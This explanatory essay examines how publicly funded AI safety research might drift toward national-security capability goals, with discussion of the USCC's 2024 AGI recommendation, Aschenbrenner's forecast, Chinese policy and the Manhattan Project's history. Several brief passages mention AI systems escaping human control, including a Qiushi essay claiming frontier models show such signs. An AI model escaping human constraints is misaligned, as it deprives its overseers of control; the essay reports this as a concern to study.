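# The drift of publicly funded AI safety research toward national-security capability goals

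## What does it mean for a public AI safety project to drift?

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on finding and reducing the harm they could cause. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and do much of the safety research. Governments fund some of this research through testing institutes and grants. Some researchers want governments to fund much more, up to an entire frontier laboratory devoted to safety.

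The usual worry about that idea is that, with a rival power close behind, officials would turn such a laboratory toward stronger AI for defence or intelligence, and taxpayers who thought they were buying safety would get a weapons programme. Researchers who study organisations call this kind of change mission drift, which *Micro Foundations of Mission Drift* (Okafor and Séllei, 2026) describes as a gradual shift from an organisation's founding purpose. The term is easy to overuse, because a budget cut or a programme that never had safety as its aim can also look like drift.

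### Why public money, and what comes with it

A technique that stops a chatbot from deceiving its users works equally well for a competitor who didn't help pay for it. In this way, safety knowledge resembles a public good, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* defines as something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Companies have little reason to pay for benefits that go to their rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that basic research has high upfront costs, so the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research. The argument is weaker for the many projects that only refine established techniques, because companies have reason to do that work anyway.

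The other reason is commercial pressure, which leads people to want a public laboratory as well as public grants. Frontier companies have a strong incentive to win market share, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out, and may build models faster than they build safeguards. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues that an AI system that cannot act on its own is safer than one that can, but has far fewer paying uses, so a company seeking revenue will build the autonomous one. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories across several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money, and the laboratories' single mission would be to defend humanity against AI systems that escape human control.

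In the same essay, Bengio warned that governments might attach conditions to their funding and use the laboratories' advances to seek military dominance, economic dominance over other countries or political dominance over opponents at home. He proposed that democracies negotiate the funding jointly and write rules that forbid the laboratories from pursuing dominance. But under his proposal the laboratories would also keep their defensive methods secret and work closely with the member states' national-security agencies. Since a design that puts safety first includes contact with those agencies, such contact is not by itself evidence that a project has drifted.

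### Four kinds of public body

How a project could change depends on what kind of body it is. An evaluation institute runs structured tests, called evaluations, of what other people's AI systems can do or how they behave. The best-known is Britain's AI Security Institute, which in December 2025 published a review of its research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of 24 countries. The United States has a counterpart, originally called the AI Safety Institute and since renamed. Institutes like these have no frontier models of their own to turn into weapons, but officials can change what they test for and who sees the results.

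Researchers outside government get their money from grant programmes, and the British institute runs some of these too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records seed grants of up to £200,000 each for work on safeguarding societal systems, up to £4 million in total, enough for twenty grants of the maximum size. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. To redirect a grant programme, a government would rewrite the call for proposals, and researchers who disliked the new call could decline to apply.

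A national laboratory is a permanent state research organisation with its own staff, buildings and computers. It often serves several purposes. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico, for example, look after nuclear weapons and also do open research. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former British prime minister founded, wanted a state laboratory for AI with a technical expert in charge, freedom from ordinary bureaucracy and tight information security. According to *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, the security was meant to keep dangerous models from hostile actors and to contain the models themselves.

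A government developer of frontier AI would go further and train the most capable models itself. People fear this kind of body most, but none yet exists as a safety project, so there is no record to examine. The think tank CFG wants a European one modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together. Its *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, thousands of times the British seed grants. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses an American version, in which the US government takes direct control of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage says he thinks a "CERN for AI" lacks support mainly because nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies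 and states.

### Safety research, capability and the cases in between

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not it does so safely. Training a model to write longer programs without help is capability research, while examining a model's internal workings for signs that it is deceiving its user is safety research. Specialists call this second kind of work interpretability, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists it alongside deception, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. A national-security capability goal is to give a state stronger AI for defence, intelligence or strategic advantage over a rival. An intelligence agency has such a goal if it wants a model to sort intercepted messages faster than a rival's analysts can.

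To test whether a model can find flaws in software, testers give it a program with known weaknesses and count how many it finds. They may also ask it to write code that exploits them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of knowledge among the things safety researchers need to assess. The test is clearly safety research if the developer uses the score to add safeguards before release. But a military cyber unit could use the same score to choose a model for breaking into a rival's networks.

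The overlap extends beyond the use of the results to the testing methods. To learn the worst a model can do, testers have to draw out its full ability with better instructions and extra tools, which also make the model better at finding flaws for anyone else who uses them. The Singapore document therefore treats methods that elicit more dangerous capability as potentially sensitive to share. Knowledge or tools that serve both protective and offensive ends are called dual use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the same difficulty for regulators. An inspector can detect and count computing power, but has more trouble telling safety research from capability research, and legitimate safety research can advance capability. Classifying the software test sensibly requires considering who receives the result and what they may do with it, as well as the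 experiment itself.

### Drift and the things that resemble it

Drift is a lasting change in what a project does, away from the purpose for which it was founded. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, instead defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. That definition could miss drift in a secret programme, which could change completely without outsiders noticing. The paper also argues, persuasively, that a departure from past behaviour can be a sound response to a changed world, so calling a change drift does not settle whether it was a mistake.

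In their reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) argue that drift is fairly easy to assess in an organisation with one mission, but much harder in one that blends several, because observers have no single fixed point to measure from. This is an obstacle for national laboratories. They also note that earlier scholars saw drift as slow, unintended and often recognised only afterwards, which would exclude a minister's open order to change course. That exclusion seems unhelpful for a public laboratory, because the public gets something other than what it paid for whether the change is announced or gradual.

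Displacement occurs when a project loses money, staff or attention to another programme while its stated purpose stays the same. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. A safety team that lost its budget under these conditions would have been displaced, although the pledge and the overall fall do not prove that cuts elsewhere paid for the AI funding.

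Narrowing is harder to spot. It restricts safety work to threats that concern the security services, such as cyberattack and biological weapons. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) helps identify what is lost by separating unintended failures of a system from deliberate attacks by an adversary. Suppose an institute stops studying whether models might escape human control but keeps testing whether they help with bioweapons. Every remaining project is respectable safety research, and the budget may even grow, but the institute no longer studies a whole class of danger.

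Some programmes aim at capability from the start. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a shared frontier developer for a group of middle-ranking AI powers, and its opening thesis lists economic competitiveness and national security among the reasons. If those states built the developer and used it for those purposes, a critic might object to the plan but could not call it drift. Likewise, anyone calling the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's AI programme, a case of drift would first need to show that its founders meant it for safety research.

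### Five observable signs

Outsiders rarely see inside a government laboratory, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. The easiest to check is the laboratory's stated purpose, as given in its founding law or order, its mission statement and its name. These texts are dated, so they establish the starting point needed to identify drift. But they are poor evidence of daily work, and an organisation can rewrite its mission for the sake of its image. Grimes and colleagues describe how Facebook did this when critics attacked its handling of personal data.

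Budget figures are less solid than they look, because they depend on what is counted as safety spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) itemises four investments that the British government announced in October 2026 under the heading "AI Security". The AI Security Institute gets an extra £120 million for testing and research. A biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, a scheme for AI-assisted cyber defence £60 million, and a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems £70 million. Counting the whole heading as safety spending gives £415 million, about three and a half times the figure for the institute alone. Neither figure shows how the institute will divide its own money.

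A project's papers, test results and tools are the most direct evidence of what it does, but some of them may be secret. A count of publications cannot show whether a laboratory that publishes less has moved to classified capability work or is keeping defensive methods from attackers, as Bengio recommended.

The chain of command shows who sets the tasks, who can dismiss the director and who reads unpublished results. Many organisations answer to more than one authority, and *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) treats accountability to several principals as a basic problem for bodies with mixed aims. A laboratory's move from a science ministry to a defence ministry shows who could redirect it, but not whether they have done so.

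Hiring may give the earliest warning of drift, since a laboratory has to recruit people before they can produce anything. A run of vacancies for specialists in offensive cyber operations, with few for interpretability researchers, could be a sign. But the same job advertisement might describe a specialist hired to break into a rival's systems or one hired to test a model's safeguards.

Research on microfinance, or small loans to poor people, gives a good reason to use several signs of drift together. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) tested the long-standing criticism that lenders were abandoning the poor for better-off customers, using 11 years of data from many countries. It used average loan size as the main measure, and also looked at lending method, main market and gender bias. It found that average loan size across the industry had not grown and that there was no trend toward individual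 loans.

### Share and amount

A hypothetical laboratory spends $200 million a year, all of it on safety research. The defence ministry then gives it another $800 million a year for work on stronger military AI. The total rises to $1 billion and the safety share falls from 100% to 20%, although safety spending has not changed. A second hypothetical laboratory also starts with $200 million a year, all for safety, but the treasury halves its budget to $100 million and spends the savings on another programme.

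| Invented case | Total budget | Safety spending | Safety share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200m | $200m | 100% | |
| Defence tasks added | $1bn | $200m | 20% | Drift, with safety spending intact |
| Budget halved, savings go elsewhere | $100m | $100m | 100% | Displacement |
| Half the budget moved to defence tasks | $200m | $100m | 50% | Drift, with a loss of safety spending |

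If the defence tasks last, the laboratory with the billion dollars has drifted, because four-fifths of its work now serves a purpose it did not start with. The laboratory with the halved budget has not drifted, because it still does only safety research, but it is the one where safety research has shrunk, by $100 million a year. Anyone who cares mainly about how much safety research gets done should worry more about the cut than about the drift.

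Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, would hesitate to say that even the billion-dollar laboratory had drifted. They say a lender that takes on richer customers to fund more loans to the poor is cross-subsidising its mission, and that drift begins when the richer customers crowd out the poor ones. They admit that this line is thin and hard to find in data, but it is still useful to ask, as a second question, whether defence work is crowding out safety work at the growing laboratory. If the safety teams gain access to a computing cluster that $200 million could never have bought, the defence money is helping their work. But if the defence tasks take the best engineers and most of the director's week, safety work can shrink even though its budget stays at $200 million. The laboratory could also drift the following year, because it now gets 80% of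 its income for defence work, and *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* identifies heavy dependence on one provider of resources as a cause of drift.

Promises about safety spending need the same care, because they can fix either a share or an amount. Gan points out that a constant share of a growing total is a growing amount. In Gan's model, a company's computing power doubles every six months, so a fixed 5% for safety doubles too. OpenAI's 2023 pledge instead promised safety research 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, a fixed amount that became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

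Fixed safety funding can also become inadequate without the budget showing it. If the $800 million of defence work in the hypothetical laboratory produces more capable systems, the safety teams have more to test and more possible failures to look for, but still have only $200 million.

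## What is meant by a Manhattan Project for AI?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who want one for AI may be thinking of its size, its speed, its secrecy, the government's control over it, its single technical goal or the race with Nazi Germany that prompted it. A project for AI could have some of these features without the others. The European laboratory that CFG wants would match the Manhattan Project's size but would not be part of a race. Bengio's nonprofit laboratories would keep secrets but would have to give up any attempt at dominance.

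For a safety project, the most important parts of the Manhattan Project comparison are the goal and the race against a rival. A laboratory can spend billions in secret and still do safety research, but one that a government founds to reach AGI before China has a national-security capability goal from the start, so it cannot drift into one. Someone who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI safety may want only the funding and urgency, but a minister may take the phrase to mean a race against an enemy.

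### The Commission's recommendation of 2024

The most prominent official call for such a project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. All 12 commissioners voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations. They chose ten as the most important and listed the one on AGI first.

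USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's technology chapter, contains the full text. The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that did everything as well as a competent professional would meet the first standard but fall well short of the second, so Congress could not have used the definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

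The commissioners proposed that Congress authorise and fund broad, multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give a "DX" rating to items that AI developers need. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to fill rated government orders before ordinary ones. A chipmaker without enough processors for both customers would have to supply the AGI project before a commercial buyer that had ordered earlier.

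The recommendation has no budget, deadline or lead agency. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* quotes a Reuters report that the commissioners stressed partnerships between government and business but offered no specific investment strategy. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He also mentioned the space race and the Apollo programme. Apollo is probably a closer match for what he described than the Manhattan Project. It was a huge, urgent effort to beat a rival to one technical goal, and it relied on private contractors, but NASA ran it in public.

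The recommendation does not include safety measures such as research on controlling an AGI, testing it before use, or dedicated funding for either. When the chapter discusses the "safe" answers that China's internet regulator demands from chatbots, it is describing political censorship. A company must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that its model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

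This omission does not prove that the commissioners were indifferent to safety, since Congress had asked them to study competition with China. But the programme they proposed was aimed at capability from the start.

Congress did not create the programme. The closest it came was a provision in the annual defence law for 2026 requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee's job is to forecast how the technology will develop and propose policy for adopting it and managing its risks, rather than to build AGI.

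### What the Commission asked for next

The commissioners dropped the AGI programme from their public requests a year later. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is mostly about controlling what China can obtain and building other technologies. On AI chips, the commissioners wanted tracking devices to detect smuggling and a rule that Chinese customers could use chips above a certain power only by renting them over the internet. Renting would let an American supplier see who was using the chips and cut off access.

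The language of national goals moved to quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations that ordinary computers cannot. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the commissioners wanted a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with significant funding. They wrote that "for the purposes of this recommendation" they presumed China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes, and was probably hiding its best work. The previous year's AGI recommendation had rested on a similar presumption but did not label it as one.

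Other requests in the 2025 list were plainly military. The commissioners proposed a government-owned factory for drones and other unmanned craft, and a Pentagon task force with authority to deploy autonomous systems quickly, including in combat. One recommendation on technology competition with China is in a classified annex, so an AGI programme could still be included there, though nothing in the public list suggests it.

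USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November 2026, with Kuiken now vice chair. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised the 30 recommendations. The commissioners worried about American use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For uses involving critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data, they wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permission. They also wanted exporters of advanced chips to show that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers need. The summary mentions no AGI programme.

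In two years, the Commission's public advice on AI went from building the most powerful system to controlling chips and foreign models. The commissioners did not withdraw the 2024 proposal, and heavy spending by private companies may have made it look unnecessary. Citing the proposal as current American policy overstates its status.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the comparison five months before the Commission did, in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In a chapter called "The Project", he forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He said he was mainly predicting such a project rather than advocating it, although he plainly thought the alternatives were worse.

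He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and that automated AI researchers would soon afterwards produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person. He believed such systems could decide a war, and that once officials understood this, they would not leave the technology with start-ups whose security could not stop Chinese spies. He expected officials to act late and clumsily, as they had at the start of the Covid pandemic. They might not formally nationalise the companies, which could instead enter a joint venture with the government or become like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, private firms that build weapons to the government's requirements. He also argued that a secure American lead would buy time for safety work.

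| Feature | The Commission's programme | Aschenbrenner's "Project" |
|---|---|---|
| Great scale | Broad multiyear contracts, no budget figure | Computing clusters costing up to a trillion dollars |
| Urgency | Top defence priority for supplies | Under way by 2027 or 2028 |
| Secrecy | Not mentioned | Central, with the core researchers in a secure facility |
| State control | Government as a paying customer | Government in charge, perhaps through contractors |
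| Technical goal | AGI | Superintelligence, with AGI on the way |
| Race | Against China | Against China |

The two proposals share an opponent and, roughly, a goal. They differ most on secrecy and control, which would determine whether outsiders could notice a change of purpose. Some readers suspected that Aschenbrenner had inspired the Commission, but the evidence for this is thin. One commenter on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* wrote that many important people had read his essay, though the commenter added that the background work began before he was involved.

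By December 2026 the government had not taken over the AI industry. Private companies still built the frontier models and decided what to train. In late September President Trump hosted their executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press described the accord as effectively letting the companies police themselves (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The government would have had little reason to ask for voluntary promises if it were about to take over the companies.

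Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, however, and he expected the change to come suddenly and late. He was right that national-security officials would become more involved, since the director of national intelligence now leads the federal effort on AI, but he predicted much more than that. Intelligence chiefs can coordinate policy for years without running a laboratory, and no public evidence shows that the government has moved researchers into a secure site or taken charge of a company's training runs.

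### Was China racing to AGI?

When the Commission published its report in 2024, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that the United States had to take this very seriously. An American programme meant to win that race would have been a response to China if Helberg was right, but could have started the race if he was wrong.

The technology chapter has plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. In 2017 China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. A Google program had just beaten the country's best player at the board game Go, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". The chapter cites an estimate that state-led investment in the chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014. Government departments planned to raise national computing power by about half between 2023 and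 2025. The armed forces wanted AI for unmanned vehicles, data processing and decision-making. The commissioners also pointed out that China had run a successful crash programme before, building an atomic bomb by 1964.

This evidence shows ambition and means, but not that the Chinese state was trying to build a system that could match people at everything. Some of the chapter's evidence points away from a single national push. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that there were too many and that they were wasting computing power. The Manhattan Project pooled scarce resources behind one goal, whereas in China dozens of firms were competing for such resources. Regulators also accepted censorship rules that the commissioners themselves argued could hold Chinese models back.

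Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made the main objection on the day the report appeared. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in the recommendation that America race to build it. The 2017 plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion in current dollars. A commercial forecast already expected the American market to reach $224 billion by then. He argued that a government that expected AGI to transform its economy would have aimed far higher than ordinary industrial growth.

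Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviets turned out to have four, against dozens on the American side, but the warnings had already helped to justify a large build-up. He also listed technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These matter less than the missing evidence, because a person can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right about the Chinese government's aims.

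Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. His critics reasonably replied that a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations. Lovely answered that if a commission with this task could not find evidence of a race, its failure was evidence against one. This would be more convincing if the commissioners had worked only from public material, but they also received classified briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex. The lack of evidence in their public report therefore weakens the claim that China was racing but does not refute it. If Congress had taken the commission's advice, it would have been asking voters to trust a premise they could not check.

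The commissioners' other defence hardly depends on China's intentions. Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. Helberg similarly told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*). On this view, America should build AGI first even if China has not yet started, because China might start later.

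That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can no longer claim that there is an emergency. A country whose rival is not racing has time to stop and test its systems, and it has to consider whether a public crash programme would persuade that rival to start its own. The Commission calls for a race without showing that there was one, and does not consider how China might respond.

### Chinese policy in 2026

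Later evidence makes the strong claim look weaker. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want AI as a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. He cited the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" programme, which both aim to spread the use of AI across the economy.

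USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), by the Commission's own researchers, describes something similar. It argues that China's open models and its factories strengthen each other. Cheap models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, and this use generates real-world data that American companies cannot easily copy. The paper still describes a contest that would shape the balance of power for decades, but one that a country can win by using AI widely even if its rival has the better model.

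Republican committee chairmen reached a darker conclusion in a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that China gives models away as a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and that much of its apparent progress rests on capabilities its developers extracted from American models. The chairmen compared the danger to that of Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment. These findings describe serious competition, but not a secret race to build AGI. A state that expected one decisive system to settle the contest would be unlikely to give its best models to everyone, including its rivals.

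China could still end up with a government AGI programme. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that it was his company's main goal. A government can get an AGI programme without planning one if it lets companies pursue AGI and the army can use the results. Chinese leaders could also change their minds before their published plans show it.

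They have meanwhile begun to discuss the danger of losing control of AI more openly. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had already seen signs in a July 2024 party document that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. He called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

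The essay in the party journal undermines the idea that the rival cannot see the danger of AI and would never slow down for it. But the essay is not law, and a government can fear losing control of AI while still trying to stay ahead, as American officials who warn about AI do.

### From the AI Action Plan to the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race, but AGI was no longer the goal. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI and compares it to the space race. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of American chips and models to allies,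 with private companies doing the building.

This plan gave safety research more attention than the Commission's recommendation did. It called on the Pentagon's research agency and other federal bodies to support work on interpretability, on keeping AI systems under control and on making them harder to attack. It justified this work partly by defence needs, because a commander cannot rely on a system that nobody can predict. A programme framed as a race can therefore still include safety research, and the commissioners could have included it in 2024 if they had wanted to. The Manhattan Project comparison returned in November 2025, when Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission likened the programme to it in urgency and ambition.

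Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 made the vocabulary harder to follow by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the government's official term. Researchers, like Aschenbrenner, use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. The order set no such threshold, so the official term also covers simple programs, such as one that sorts a department's post. In a budget line or speech, "American leadership in Super Intelligence" may therefore mean only leadership in AI in general. Readers of American documents have to check the date before deciding whether an official is talking about AGI.

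Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

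Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. He promised it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), he did not say what powers it would have or outline any specific actions or oversight.

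Intelligence and defence officials hold two of the Force's four seats, so it looks more like a security body than a scientific one. No member comes from the government's own AI testing institute or from the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission. But the Force's stated aim covers consumers as well as rivals, and a chairman from the intelligence world could push for better safeguards as easily as for stronger weapons. Trump has not given the Force a laboratory or a technical goal, and he has not announced a budget for it. It has only two of the features people associate with a Manhattan Project, a race against rivals and direct access to the president. Its effect on a safety programme would depend on whether Trump lets it move other agencies' money and staff.

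## What became of the original Manhattan Project's aims?

The Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it had disappeared. Many of the scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. In November 1944, American investigators established that Germany had no such bomb, but almost everyone kept working. The project was a weapons programme from the start, so it is not an example of a safety project turning into a military one. The civilian agency that took over from the army in 1947 is a closer comparison for AI, because it had to study how nuclear reactors might fail while also persuading companies to build them.

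### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that uranium could make an extremely powerful bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom eight months earlier. According to *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee of scientists at the Project's Chicago laboratory, American scientists had pushed for a large military programme mainly because they knew Germans were working on the weapon.

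The German bomb effort was much weaker than feared. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* says that by the end of 1942 the Germans had judged a bomb unlikely to succeed, and that they never built an industrial programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, sent an intelligence team called the Alsos mission to find out how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. In a passage reprinted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit called the evidence irrefutable and noted that the first American test was still eight months away.

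Groves seems to have kept this quiet. His biographer Stan Norris, commenting on the nuclear historian Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), says that Groves was convinced by early December and tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. Norris adds that nobody knows how many of them heard anyway. The Franck Report, written by seven scientists, some of them senior, supports his account. It says they had lived in constant apprehension of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, almost six months after Strasbourg.

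The army had always seen the bomb as more than an answer to Germany. When the Project's military committee discussed possible targets in May 1943, its members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, because they thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. The switch to Japan therefore looked like a change of purpose to a physicist who had joined to stop Hitler, but not to Groves, whose job was to build a weapon that would help win the war.

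### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, is the best-known scientist to have left over the change. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat stayed nine more months. He asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

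Rotblat's departure had little effect on his colleagues because he could not tell them why he was leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily disproved the allegations, but the officer still insisted that he keep his reason secret, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

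Historians give a more complicated account of Rotblat's departure than he did. Wellerstein reports that the biographer Andrew Brown argues the British partly pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists who wanted to go home and see their old chief, a known Communist. The head of the British mission could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Brown and Wellerstein both find the remark about the Soviets plausible, though Wellerstein thinks it almost too perfect. This history casts little doubt on Rotblat's convictions, but it makes him a weaker example of a scientist changing course on principle alone.

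The reason Rotblat heard most often from people who stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to argue about its use only after the test or the peace. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral objection and were happy to let others decide how to use their work. He gathered these reasons from conversations rather than a survey, and he had a personal stake in the answer. But these are all ordinary motives, and they would keep people working in a laboratory whose purpose had changed without anyone forcing them to.

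### What the scientists in Chicago asked for

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists in Chicago formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck soon after they heard this, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). They finished their report within days.

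Franck's committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If that did not end the war, America could still use the bomb on Japan with the approval of the United Nations and the public at home. The committee argued that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust any American proposal for international control, and that without such control an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first use. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

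The Franck Report had a second argument, meant for officials who thought international control was hopeless. If a race was inevitable, America should delay its start and use the time to build a larger stockpile while its rivals remained unsure whether such a bomb would work. This purely strategic case for restraint also failed. The Interim Committee confirmed its advice on 21 June. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog about weapons policy, the war secretary Henry Stimson and his advisers, including the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the report unpersuasive. Military censors later inked out parts of the text, including a full sentence just after the explanation that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly.

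Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, then tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman, directly. The first draft of his petition, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, asked Truman not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the milder version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). It asked that America first publish its surrender terms in detail and give Japan a chance to accept them, but conceded that bombing might become necessary if Japan refused.

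Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the *Szilard Petition* before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to it. Groves had already written to Winston Churchill's science adviser for ideas on how to combat Szilard. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two official lists that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates they had left the Project. He concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the Project let many people go after the war whether or not they had signed.

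The appeals had more influence after Hiroshima. Many scientists then decided to organise, and Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* describes how their groups merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Its members also lobbied Congress to end the army's control of it.

### Civilian control with a military priority

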